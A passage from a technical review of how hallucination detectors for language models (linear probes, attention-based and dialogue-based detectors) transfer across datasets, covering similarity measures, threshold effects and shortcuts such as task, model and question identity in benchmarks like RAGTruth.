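The obvious way to compare two linear probes is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, w_A and w_B. Across pairs of datasets, this explained 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.56). The paper's alternative, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98%:

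cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / [√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations, which records how much they vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along a few directions. Ordinary cosine weights all dimensions equally, including those that hardly affect any score.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the ordinary cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine can differ. Suppose the target activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, with no correlation, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92, so they appear almost opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 25)/(100 + 25), or 0.60, because they have the same weight on the dimension where the activations vary most.

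Mahalanobis cosine similarity is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same target answers. When the target activations are centred on zero by subtracting their average, probe A gives an answer x the score w_Aᵀx, and probe B gives it w_Bᵀx. Over the whole target dataset, the covariance of the two scores is w_AᵀΣw_B, and their variances are w_AᵀΣw_A and w_BᵀΣw_B. The formula divides the covariance by the square roots of both variances, which gives the correlation coefficient.

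In the paper's comparison, probe A is trained on the source dataset and probe B on the target. Probe B is almost perfect, since every in-domain score is above 0.95. If A's scores correlate strongly with B's, A must therefore rank the answers well too. If they don't correlate, A should be near chance, and if the correlation is strongly negative, A will rank the answers backwards. This explains much of the R² of 0.98.

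A rough calculation shows why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Assume that scores within each class follow a normal distribution, that the two classes are equally large and equally spread out, and that whatever part of A's score is unrelated to B's carries no information about the label. A's transfer AUROC then depends only on its correlation with B and on B's in-domain AUROC:

| In-domain AUROC of probe B | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.50 | Correlation 0.75 | Correlation 1 |
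|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Each row is nearly a straight line, but the slopes are very different. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* stays close to the top row throughout. On data like Vankadaru and colleagues' medical exam questions, where Meditron's in-domain scores were about 0.6, even a perfect correlation would go with a poor transfer score. Across datasets of mixed difficulty, the correlation alone would probably predict transfer less well than 0.98 suggests. The simulations in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gave an R² of at least 0.957 under five distributions, but they don't test the effect of mixed difficulty because each one compares probes on a single test set.

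The larger limitation is that fitting w_B requires target labels, although the covariance matrix can be estimated from unlabelled answers. The paper's simulations also compare each probe with one fitted on the test distribution. Anyone with the labels to train probe B could use them to measure probe A's AUROC directly. The measure therefore explains why transfer succeeded or failed, but it can't forecast the result on an unlabelled target. The paper presents the measure as an account of the geometry and doesn't offer a version for unlabelled data, but its statement that the measure "near-perfectly predicts" generalisation could easily be misread as a claim that it can make such forecasts.

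### When distant data are easier

Greater distance can even accompany better transfer. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) studied detectors of AI-written text, which face a similar transfer problem. They trained five detectors to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones, then tested them on text from five other language models. They also measured the distance between each model's text and ChatGPT's in the embeddings of DeBERTa, a language model that encodes text rather than writing it.

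These are the results for the detector based on BERT, another model of that kind. The distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another:

| Model that wrote the text | Distance from ChatGPT's text | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.471 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.741 | 0.033 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.019 | 0.006 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.105 | −0.003 |
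| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.015 | 0.023 |

The two nearest models caused the largest losses. Every correlation between distance and loss was negative, from −0.298 to −0.443, across all five detectors, two question sets and three distance measures.

This is weak evidence for a general rule that distant text is easier. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.027. Even that overstates the evidence, because the p-values were calculated as if the 25 combinations of detector and model were independent, although there were only five distances, each used five times. Most of the losses were also small. Still, a researcher who assumed that nearer data are safer would have been misled in this experiment.

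This may be because the detectors have to separate machine text from human text, while the distance compares machine text only with other machine text. A model whose style differs from ChatGPT's may write more like a human or less like one, and the distance is the same in both cases. Something similar could happen with hallucinations, since Cavus and colleagues' classifiers transferred well to BioASQ despite its different subject.

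### Forecasts without target labels

Some researchers have tried to predict the loss itself instead of relying on a distance. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, studied this problem for language-processing models in commercial use, where labelling new test data over and over is slow and expensive. They used three kinds of evidence:

- The divergence, estimated by training a classifier to tell source from target.
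- The model's confidence on the target. A fall in confidence may signal a fall in accuracy.
- Reverse classification accuracy. The model labels the target data, a new model learns from those labels, and its accuracy on the labelled source data indicates whether they made sense.

On sentiment classification and sequence labelling, *To Annotate or Not?* reports that its best predictions of performance loss had an error of only about 2%. This is encouraging, but *Predicting Temporal Performance Drop of Deployed Production Spoken Language Understanding Models* describes the approach as a regression on a combination of measures, not on a distance alone. A regression has to be fitted to losses already measured, so it still needs labels from other domains, if not from the new one. The same paper notes that methods that only compare data distributions can detect performance loss only indirectly.

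Applying this to hallucination detectors would require many more transfer results than a typical paper contains. Four datasets give only six distances if the measure is symmetric, very few for fitting a regression. Testing such a forecast would also require holding out whole datasets. If TriviaQA appeared in both the fitting and the test pairs, the regression could learn that TriviaQA is a hard target without learning anything about similarity.

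A developer could run one check without labels by training probes on several sources and correlating the scores they give to target answers. Two probes that both rank answers almost perfectly must largely agree, so a correlation near zero would prove that at least one of them works poorly. Strong agreement would be much weaker evidence that both work well, since both might respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as answer length.

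Labelling a modest sample is often better than relying on these distances. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.80 measured on 100 hallucinated and 100 correct answers has a standard error of about 0.03. That is too imprecise to rank two detectors that score 0.80 and 0.82, but it is easily precise enough to distinguish a detector that works from one near chance. None of the distances has reliably made that distinction for hallucination.

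## Whether one detector can cover dissimilar datasets

Whether one detector can cover dissimilar datasets depends on why probes fail on data unlike their training data. Language models may have no general signal of truthfulness. Wrong answers to trivia and to arithmetic would then produce unrelated signals, and a detector could be robust only on data like its training data. Or, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests, a general signal exists but training on one dataset doesn't find it. If so, a developer could build a detector that covers dissimilar data, and could test it on whole datasets left out of training.

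### Training on many datasets

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a general signal by training probes on unusually varied data. They collected 49 datasets in 17 groups, which they call tasks. They trained the probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on the other eight, which came from the remaining three tasks: short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion.

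They used two linear probes. One is a logistic regression, and the other, the mass-mean probe, simply takes the direction from the average activation of false answers to the average activation of correct ones. The baseline asks the language model itself whether an answer is correct, with a few examples in the prompt. These are the average accuracies on the eight test datasets for LLaMA2-7b-chat, where guessing would give 50%:

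| Detector | Training on TruthfulQA only | Training on 41 datasets from other tasks | Training on all 49 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| Mass-mean probe | 50.7% | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| The model's own verdict | 63.3% | 64.8% | 68.7% |

The logistic regression trained only on TruthfulQA scored 82.3% on held-out TruthfulQA questions but fell almost to chance on other datasets. Training on 41 datasets raised its accuracy by about 15 points, although none of them shared a task with the test data. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added tasks, but 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. A developer who can label only 400 answers should therefore probably spread them over many datasets.

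Adding the test dataset to the training data improves the mass-mean probe by only 1.1 points. This small gain is weak evidence of good transfer, because one dataset among 49 barely changes the averages that define the probe. The logistic regression can adapt more to individual datasets, so its gain of 9.8 points better indicates how much remains specific to each one. More than half of that gain comes from the two summarisation datasets.

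The study is only indirect evidence about hallucination, because the language model being probed didn't write the answers. For multiple-choice datasets, Liu and colleagues used the wrong options as false answers, and for most of the others GPT-4-turbo wrote convincing ones. A probe could learn to recognise GPT-4-turbo's style, which would help it on any dataset where GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers. Style probably doesn't fully explain the probes' accuracy, since the mass-mean probe also scored 73% on Story Cloze, a set of stories that includes its own wrong endings.

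The mass-mean probe's advantage over simpler methods also varied a lot between models. It beat the better of two baselines by 12.8 points on Mistral-7b but by only 1.2 points on LLaMA2-13b-chat, where asking the model was nearly as good.

### Directions that differ between tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained linear probes on language models' own answers to seven datasets: TriviaQA, NQ, SimpleQA (short factual questions), SQuAD, BioASQ, and two sets of mathematics problems, SVAMP and GSM8K. With Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but not to or from the biology and mathematics datasets. For most pairs of probes, the cosine similarity between weight vectors was below 0.5, compared with more than 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ.

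Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on six datasets scored substantially lower on a seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. They then used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of six probes, each trained on one of the other datasets, but this also scored lower than the seventh dataset's own probe. A more complex detector, with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing between them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several "geometries of truth" and that these are "irreconcilable".

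*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares the directions that separate correct from incorrect answers on ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU-Biology and TruthfulQA in five language models. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were between −0.17 and 0.17. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Biology both consist of multiple-choice science questions, so even a shared subject and format didn't produce closely aligned directions.

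Probes trained on different datasets can share a general signal even when the cosine between their weight vectors is low. Suppose each probe's weight vector is the sum of a shared component of length 1 and a dataset-specific component of length 3, with all these components at right angles to each other. The cosine between any two probes is then 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, even though both contain the shared component.

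Adding up n such probes gives a shared component of length n and a specific remainder of length 3√n, because the specific components point in different directions and partly cancel:

| Probes added together | Shared component | Specific remainder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.3 | 0.82 |
| 41 | 41 | 19.2 | 2.1 |

Real probes won't be this simple, but the example shows how six training datasets could be too few to isolate a general signal that 41 would reveal. It also shows why the best weighted sum of six probes should fall short on the seventh dataset even if a general signal exists, since none of the six contains the component specific to that dataset.

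Azizian and colleagues also trained one linear probe on all seven datasets together, and it performed only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. That result fits poorly with the word "irreconcilable", and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a similar success with ten datasets. Azizian and colleagues note that the joint probe did about as well as the sum of the separate probes, and argue that overlapping probes would have interfered with each other. However, probes that overlapped by pointing the same way would have reinforced each other, so this result rules out serious conflict between the probes but not similarity.

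Joint training also does not prove that a general signal exists, because a single weight vector can hold seven nearly independent rules, each of which affects mainly its own dataset. Leaving the target dataset out of training is a better test. On that test the two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since both found that training only on other datasets gives worse results than including the target. Liu and colleagues emphasise how far their probes score above chance, while Azizian and colleagues emphasise how far theirs fall below in-domain scores. A general signal that is weaker than the dataset-specific ones would explain both findings.

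A user could try to compensate for weak transfer with a stricter threshold. Azizian and colleagues tested this by trying to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on a dataset left out of training. The probe's ordinary threshold accepted 34% of wrong answers on average and 52% of correct ones. A more cautious threshold, set using labelled answers from the other datasets, accepted 9% of wrong answers but only 24% of correct ones.

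### Sudden changes in a follow-up dialogue

*Beyond In-Domain Detection* looks for a general signal in how a model behaves after it has answered. It defines generalisable hallucination detection as training a detector on one domain so that it performs well across several related ones. The definition sets no limit on how different the domains may be and no minimum score, so what "generalisable" means depends heavily on the test used.

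The proposed detector, SpikeScore, continues the conversation with follow-up prompts until the model has given 20 answers, including the original. SAPLMA, trained on the source dataset, gives each answer a score S. The paper's hypothesis is that a model that starts from a false answer contradicts itself more abruptly, which makes these scores jump. SpikeScore is the largest value in the dialogue of

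|S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)|

Scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2 on consecutive turns give |0.2 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.3, while a steady rise from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5 gives 0. This calculation could help with transfer because it cancels any error that affects every turn equally. If SAPLMA scored every legal answer 0.2 too high, it would rank legal answers wrongly against medical ones, but each dialogue's SpikeScore would stay the same.

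The experiments train each detector on one of six datasets and test it on the other five. The datasets cover trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, conversation and two kinds of mathematics. These are the AUROC scores averaged over the six training datasets:

| Language model | SAPLMA | Best untrained baseline | ICR Probe | SpikeScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.569 | 0.650 | 0.746 | 0.747 |
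| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.576 | 0.702 | 0.744 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 | 0.738 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.579 | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.787 |

SpikeScore has the highest average for every model. Its lead over ICR Probe, which tracks how activations change inside the model, is about 0.04 for two models but negligible for Llama-3.2-3B. For that model, ICR Probe did better with three of the six training datasets.

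Much of SpikeScore's success doesn't depend on what SAPLMA learned from the source. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation with an untrained score, which estimates how deeply the model is reasoning, reached 0.760, still above ICR Probe. The instability of the dialogue seems to be the main thing that carries over, so the result is weak evidence that probes can find a general direction of truth.

Users can't tell what score to expect on any one dataset, because the paper describes its results both as means over the five test datasets and as scores on a pool that mixes them. Neither description fits all the numbers. One version of SpikeScore uses perplexity and needs no training, so its results can differ only because each test leaves out a different dataset. On Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 0.81 when CoQA was left out and between 0.63 and 0.70 when another dataset was. If these scores are means, its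 AUROC on CoQA must be about 0.03, which is hard to believe.

If the main results are pooled scores, they conflict with the paper's own theorem. With the averages and spreads measured on Llama-3.1-8B, the theorem implies a probability of at least 0.775 that a hallucinated answer in the pool scores higher than a correct one. That probability is the AUROC, but the paper reports 0.745 with CommonsenseQA as the source. The comparison between detectors is still informative if all of them were scored the same way. But the paper's suggestion that CoQA is an especially good training source is doubtful, because the perplexity version improves in the same way without training.

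A smaller experiment avoided this problem by reporting each target separately. It trained the detectors on CoQA and tested them on TriviaQA and RAGTruth, with passages from a retrieval system. SpikeScore scored between 0.76 and 0.87 and beat ICR Probe in all eight comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.09. But CoQA also supplies passages, so these targets are closer to the training data than mathematics would be.

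Checking each answer through dialogue requires 19 extra answers. Semantic entropy also needs extra answers, but a system can generate those at the same time, whereas it must generate dialogue turns one after another. Performance levels off after 15 to 20 turns, so shorter dialogues can save some time. Much longer dialogues tend to lower the scores slightly because those that began with a correct answer also start to drift.

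### Detectors with little or nothing to fit

Another way to keep a detector from learning the peculiarities of one dataset is to have it learn very little. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HaluBench, which combines questions and passages from six sources: RAGTruth, CovidQA, PubMedQA, FinanceBench, DROP and HaluEval. Qwen3-8B read existing answers, and five published detectors used its attention to judge whether the passages supported them. Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the model computes it in 1,152 separate units called heads.

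One detector, RAUQ, needs no labels. The other four used about 150 labelled answers per source to choose a single setting, such as a layer or a group of heads. These are the average AUROC scores over the six possible sources:

| Detector | What the labels choose | Same source | Other five sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | Nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| INTRYGUE | The number of heads of one type | 0.66 | 0.65 |
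| LLM-Check | A layer | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| TOHA | Heads | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Lookback Lens (adapted) | Up to 10 heads | 0.66 | 0.51 |

RAUQ and INTRYGUE transferred with almost no loss in performance, while Lookback Lens fell to chance level. The Lookback Lens result applies only to the simplified version that Volodichev and colleagues used, because the published method trains a probe on all attention heads.

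Choosing heads on one source can fail because a head that is useful there may behave differently on other data, or because it scored highest by chance. If none of the 1,152 heads carried any signal and their scores were independent, the best one would still probably reach an AUROC of about 0.65 on 150 evenly divided answers. Chance can't explain everything, since Lookback Lens scored 0.88 on held-out RAGTruth answers after fitting on RAGTruth. But the heads it chose on CovidQA scored only 0.31 on RAGTruth, which means they tended to rank the answers in reverse order.

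Unlike in the study of 41 datasets, more varied training data didn't help much here. With heads selected using all six sources, Lookback Lens scored 0.36 on RAGTruth and averaged 0.48. A probe with thousands of weights can combine signals from different datasets, while a detector limited to one setting can only use a compromise between them.

RAUQ and INTRYGUE work poorly on some datasets, despite their small losses. INTRYGUE scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on RAGTruth and HaluEval but between 0.38 and 0.41 on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. It always treats high values as signs of hallucination, but on DROP correct answers tended to get the higher values. Fitting it on DROP itself gave only 0.39, because fitting uses the labels to choose the number of heads and can't reverse the direction of the score. RAUQ scored higher on DROP (0.66) than on RAGTruth (0.58).

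A detector without fitted parameters can still fail on new data. Its designers chose which signal to measure and which direction indicates hallucination, probably after seeing how the signal behaved on familiar datasets. Those choices may be wrong for another dataset, even though the detector was never trained and so could not have overfitted. Such a detector therefore needs testing on each new kind of data.

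None of the five detectors scored above 0.53 on FinanceBench, whichever source they used, including FinanceBench itself. With about 150 test answers per source and typical margins of error of 0.09, a score of 0.53 is indistinguishable from guessing.

Volodichev and colleagues had more success with their own probes, which combine hidden states with attention features and reached 0.881 on HaluBench. However, they trained those probes on answers from the same benchmark and tested only the published detectors for transfer. The 0.881 is also a combined figure for the six sources, so the probes could still have failed on FinanceBench.

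### Adapting to unlabelled answers

A detector can also adjust to each new dataset. *TruthPrInt* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) does this with ComnHallu, a method for models that describe images. Here, a hallucination is an object that the model mentions but that isn't in the image's reference description.

ComnHallu collects activations from the training and test domains, centres each set on zero and finds the directions in which it varies most. Let the columns of K_train and K_test be these directions. The detector learns from training activations in the form hᵀK_train, and test activations enter it as

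hᵀK_test(K_testᵀK_train)

The first two matrices keep only the part of an activation that lies along the test domain's main directions. The last matrix converts that part to the training domain's coordinates. None of these steps uses test-domain labels.

In one test, Duan and colleagues trained a detector on activations from MiniGPT-4 and applied it to another model, Llava-1.5, with images from a different collection. The detector transferred poorly when it used ordinary activations, but with aligned activations it still detected hallucinations with few false alarms. Both domains consisted of image descriptions, so the test changed the model and the images but not the task.

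Success with this method is evidence that a detector can transfer with adaptation, not without it. Like HaloScope in its transfer test, ComnHallu first needs unlabelled data from the new domain. It also builds a new projection for every target, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee that the next alignment will work. Matching the main directions of variation can't show which side contains the hallucinations, so a signal that reverses, as INTRYGUE's did on DROP, could still rank answers backwards after alignment.

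## What distorts a transfer score, and the controls

A detector can score lower on a new dataset without getting worse at recognising hallucinations, and it can score well there without recognising them at all. Most causes of these distortions are fairly easy to control for, but few studies apply more than one or two of the controls.

### Hallucination rates and alarm thresholds

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six untrained detection methods on answers from four small language models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). The models hallucinated in 93% of their answers on TruthfulQA, 74% on NQ and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, which the paper uses as its commonsense set.

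Cherif chose the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 on one dataset and applied it to the others. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated, with recall R, the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). These are the averages over the six methods:

| Threshold chosen on | ARC-Challenge | NQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
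| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| NQ | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Thresholds seem to transfer perfectly between NQ and TruthfulQA and to fail completely on ARC-Challenge. Cherif attributes the pattern mainly to the hallucination rates. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 20% of correct ones on every dataset. For 1,000 answers, the results would be:

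| Hallucination rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 744 of 930 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2.5% | 20 of 25 | 195 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The detector separates hallucinated from correct answers equally well in all three rows. Its AUROC would be the same in each, because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of hallucinated answers. F1 falls to 0.17 because false alarms greatly outnumber the few hallucinations.

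The last column also casts doubt on the apparent success of transfer between NQ and TruthfulQA. Flagging every answer would score about 0.85 on NQ and 0.96 on TruthfulQA, so the transferred thresholds did worse than no detector. A search for the best F1 on TruthfulQA should have found that option, which suggests that the search did not cover every threshold.

*Grounding Probes* found a similar drop with a much stronger detector. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, its best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on RAGTruth answers, 34.9% of which were hallucinated. On answers from the two language models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time, F1 was about 0.40. If the probe's precision and recall were equal on the full test set, the lower hallucination rate alone would reduce F1 to about 0.53. The rest of the drop would then need another cause, such as hallucinations that are harder to recognise.

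Ranking transfer and threshold transfer are therefore separate claims. AUROC can support a claim of ranking transfer. To support a claim of threshold transfer, researchers should report the shares of hallucinated and correct answers that the old threshold flags on the target. Neither share changes merely because hallucinations become rarer, and a user who knows the local hallucination rate can calculate precision from the two shares.

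### The JSON cue in RAGTruth

Hallucination rates can also differ between tasks in the same dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) reports a clear case in RAGTruth, which mixes three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and data-to-text, where the model describes a business from a structured JSON record. LLaMA-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A detector could therefore score well just by detecting JSON in the prompt.

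To test how well this cue alone predicts hallucination, Dubanowska and colleagues built a naive classifier that marks every data-to-text answer as hallucinated and every other answer as correct, without using the answer's content. They compared its performance with published results for SAPLMA, semantic entropy probes and ReDeEP. ReDeEP measures how much the model attends to the supplied text and how strongly the model's stored knowledge changes its predictions.

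| Detector | AUROC on all of RAGTruth, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|
| Naive classifier | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, scored by token | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, scored by chunk of text | 0.746 |

The published results imply that the test set had 150 answers for each of three tasks, of which 123, 52 and 51 were hallucinated. The naive classifier flags every answer from the first task, so it flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and 27 of the 224 correct ones (12.1%). Because it gives only yes-or-no verdicts, its AUROC is ½ × (1 + 0.544 − 0.121), or 0.712. Task identity is such a useful cue because 73% of the comparisons behind this AUROC pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one from a different task.

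The control is to score each task separately:

| Detector | Language model | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| ReDeEP | LLaMA-2-13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| ReDeEP | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 |
| Linear probe | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

Every pooled score is higher than the score on any single task. The first row implies that ReDeEP ranked about 80% of the pairs from different tasks correctly but only 55% of the pairs from the same task. For the model in that row, an ordinary linear probe beat ReDeEP on all three tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise the JSON task from LLaMA-2-7B's activations, and the probe reached an AUROC of 1.0. The cue is therefore easy to read from the activations, although this doesn't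 prove that any particular detector uses it.

*Grounding Probes* reports the same effect for MiniCheck, a model that checks whether a text supports a claim. MiniCheck scored 0.663 on RAGTruth overall but only 0.490 to 0.605 on the individual tasks. The paper's own probes did much better under this control, scoring 0.879 to 0.894 overall and at least 0.770 on every task.

### How badly the detectors transferred

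Dubanowska and colleagues then tested the detectors on other data. ReDeEP learns no weights from labels, but it has settings to tune. On Dolly, another set of document-based answers, ReDeEP with LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.622 when its settings were tuned on Dolly and 0.501 when they were tuned on RAGTruth. The drop was smaller on RAGTruth, from 0.754 with settings tuned on RAGTruth to 0.723 with settings tuned on Dolly.

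The main transfer test, which used LLaMA-2-7B, transferred the detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD. ReDeEP scored 0.516 and SAPLMA 0.552, while the linear probe and two other classifiers scored between 0.485 and 0.514. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that detectors cannot currently generalise to unfamiliar data.

That conclusion is stronger for ReDeEP and SAPLMA than for the others. One of the other classifiers reads features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. Its published AUROC on RAGTruth questions exactly matches the value implied by its precision and recall at a single threshold, so the AUROC must have been calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. In five of the six transfers between RAGTruth tasks, this classifier flagged every answer, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5 however well the underlying scores rank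 the answers. The linear probe's figures show the same pattern. Some of the near-random results may therefore be threshold failures, and recalculating AUROC from the scores would show whether they are.

Transfer succeeded in at least one case, where SAPLMA scored higher on data-to-text after training on summaries (0.653) than after training on data-to-text itself (0.533). Dubanowska and colleagues acknowledge that some detectors may work well on particular combinations of datasets or narrower kinds of hallucination, and that new methods could lead to different conclusions.

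Their guidelines start with a precise definition of hallucination. Researchers should then compare a detector with naive classifiers and simple linear probes, and tune it on one dataset before testing it on another, even if the detector needs no labels. They should also check that a supposed truth signal handles negation and other logical operations correctly. Finally, the detector should try to mark which words are wrong. The RAGTruth dataset makes this possible because people annotated its answers word by word, but *RAGTruth* (2024), the paper that introduced it, found word-level detection still far from reliable.

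### Recognising the model or the question

Scoring each RAGTruth task separately still leaves a shortcut, because the dataset mixes answers from six language models. On data-to-text, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinated in 26% and 28% of their answers, while the three LLaMA-2 models did so in 84% to 95%. With equal numbers of answers from these five models, a classifier that flagged all answers in LLaMA's style and no others would have an AUROC of about 0.82. That is the baseline for judging the scores of 0.861 to 0.880 that *Grounding Probes* reports for data-to-text. The paper also compares detectors one language model at a time, which removes this shortcut.

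HalluScan contains a smaller example. Its best result on ARC-Challenge is an AUROC of 0.932, pooled across four language models, for a method that measures agreement among five sampled answers. Three of the models made no errors, so all five hallucinated answers came from the fourth, SmolLM2-1.7B. Among SmolLM2's answers alone, the method scored only 0.778. Much of the pooled score must come from giving SmolLM2's answers higher hallucination scores than the other models' answers.

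A detector can also judge the question instead of the answer. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are about obscure films and half about famous ones, and the model gets 80% of the obscure ones wrong but only 20% of the famous ones. A detector that only distinguished obscure films from famous ones would have an AUROC of 0.80 on this dataset, but 0.50 on a medical dataset, where that distinction is useless. The drop would look like a failure to transfer, even though the detector had not learned to detect hallucinations on the film dataset either.

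Training a second probe on the activations at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, shows how much the question alone can predict. This question-only probe should be trained and tested on the same datasets as the detector. If both score 0.75 on the target dataset, there is little evidence that information from the answer helped the detector. A high score for the question-only probe isn't necessarily a fault, because people running a service may want to know which questions its model will probably get wrong. But it does mean that the detector can't be relied on to choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

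Sampling several answers to each question allows a more direct test. Researchers can keep the questions that produced both correct and hallucinated answers and compare only answers to the same question. A detector that uses only the question scores 0.50 on this test. Cavus and colleagues excluded these mixed questions from their training data, so a detector that could tell which questions led to hallucinations could label every training example without reading the answer.

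Even answer length can be a strong cue. *Grounding Probes* found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.712 on RAGTruth's question-answering task, but was close to chance on the other two tasks, at 0.515 for summaries and 0.482 for data-to-text. A detector that relied on length would look useful on question answering and transfer badly to the other tasks. The probes scored 0.858 to 0.870 on question answering, so they must use more than length.

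### Targets that are easier or harder

A transfer score can be higher than the in-domain score simply because the two are computed on different questions. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) reports such a case. Its detector targets errors that arise when one phrase in a question pulls the model towards the wrong answer. In one example, the model is asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. but was never associated with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton, possibly because it associates the record label more strongly with him.

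The detector blanks out each two-word stretch of the question in turn and measures how much the model's preference between the two candidate answers changes. It then deletes the most influential stretch and repeats the procedure on what remains. If the original answer was wrong, the remaining evidence may lead the model to prefer the right one, whereas a model that was right usually just becomes less certain. A logistic regression learns to distinguish these patterns, using the model's activations as additional input.

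Tong and colleagues trained the detector on questions about scientists and tested it without changes on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings:

| Language model | Scientists, in-domain | All new subjects | Athletes | Musicians | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.910 | 0.931 | 0.955 | 0.897 | 0.945 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.872 | 0.860 | 0.856 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.724 | 0.911 |

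The transfer gap is negative for Llama and Mistral, possibly because the new questions are easier for the detector, though Tong and colleagues don't claim this. They warn that the two scores come from different populations, with different hallucination rates and subjects, and treat the transfer score only as evidence that the ranking still works on new subjects.

An in-domain score from the target would help show whether the target was easier, and rivals' scores on both datasets also help. On Llama's answers, a linear probe rose from 0.730 on scientists to 0.753 on the new subjects, while SAPLMA fell from 0.671 to 0.612. The new detector scored 0.18 higher than the linear probe on both, so its advantage over that rival transferred whether or not the target was easier.

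The comparison omits untrained baselines on the new subjects, on the grounds that a test of frozen parameters doesn't apply to methods that have no parameters to freeze. On the questions about scientists, semantic entropy scored 0.518 and SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether sampled answers support the original one, scored 0.593. The new detector would probably have beaten both on the new subjects as well.

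An inflated in-domain score, by contrast, exaggerates the loss from transfer. The scientist dataset asks several questions about each person, so a random split puts the same people in both training and test data. For Llama, a small neural probe scored 0.904 with a random split but 0.765 when all the questions about a person stayed on one side. Compared with the linear probe's transfer score of 0.753, the loss would appear to be a serious 0.15 with the random split but about 0.01 with the stricter one. The new detector was much less sensitive to the split, scoring 0.917 with the random split and 0.908 with the stricter one. Splitting by person, or by passage in a reading dataset, avoids this problem and requires no extra resources.

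### Labels

Changing the dataset often changes who or what labels the answers. In Dubanowska and colleagues' transfer test, people labelled the RAGTruth answers, while LLaMA-3-70B labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. Part of any drop in score could therefore come from the change of labeller.

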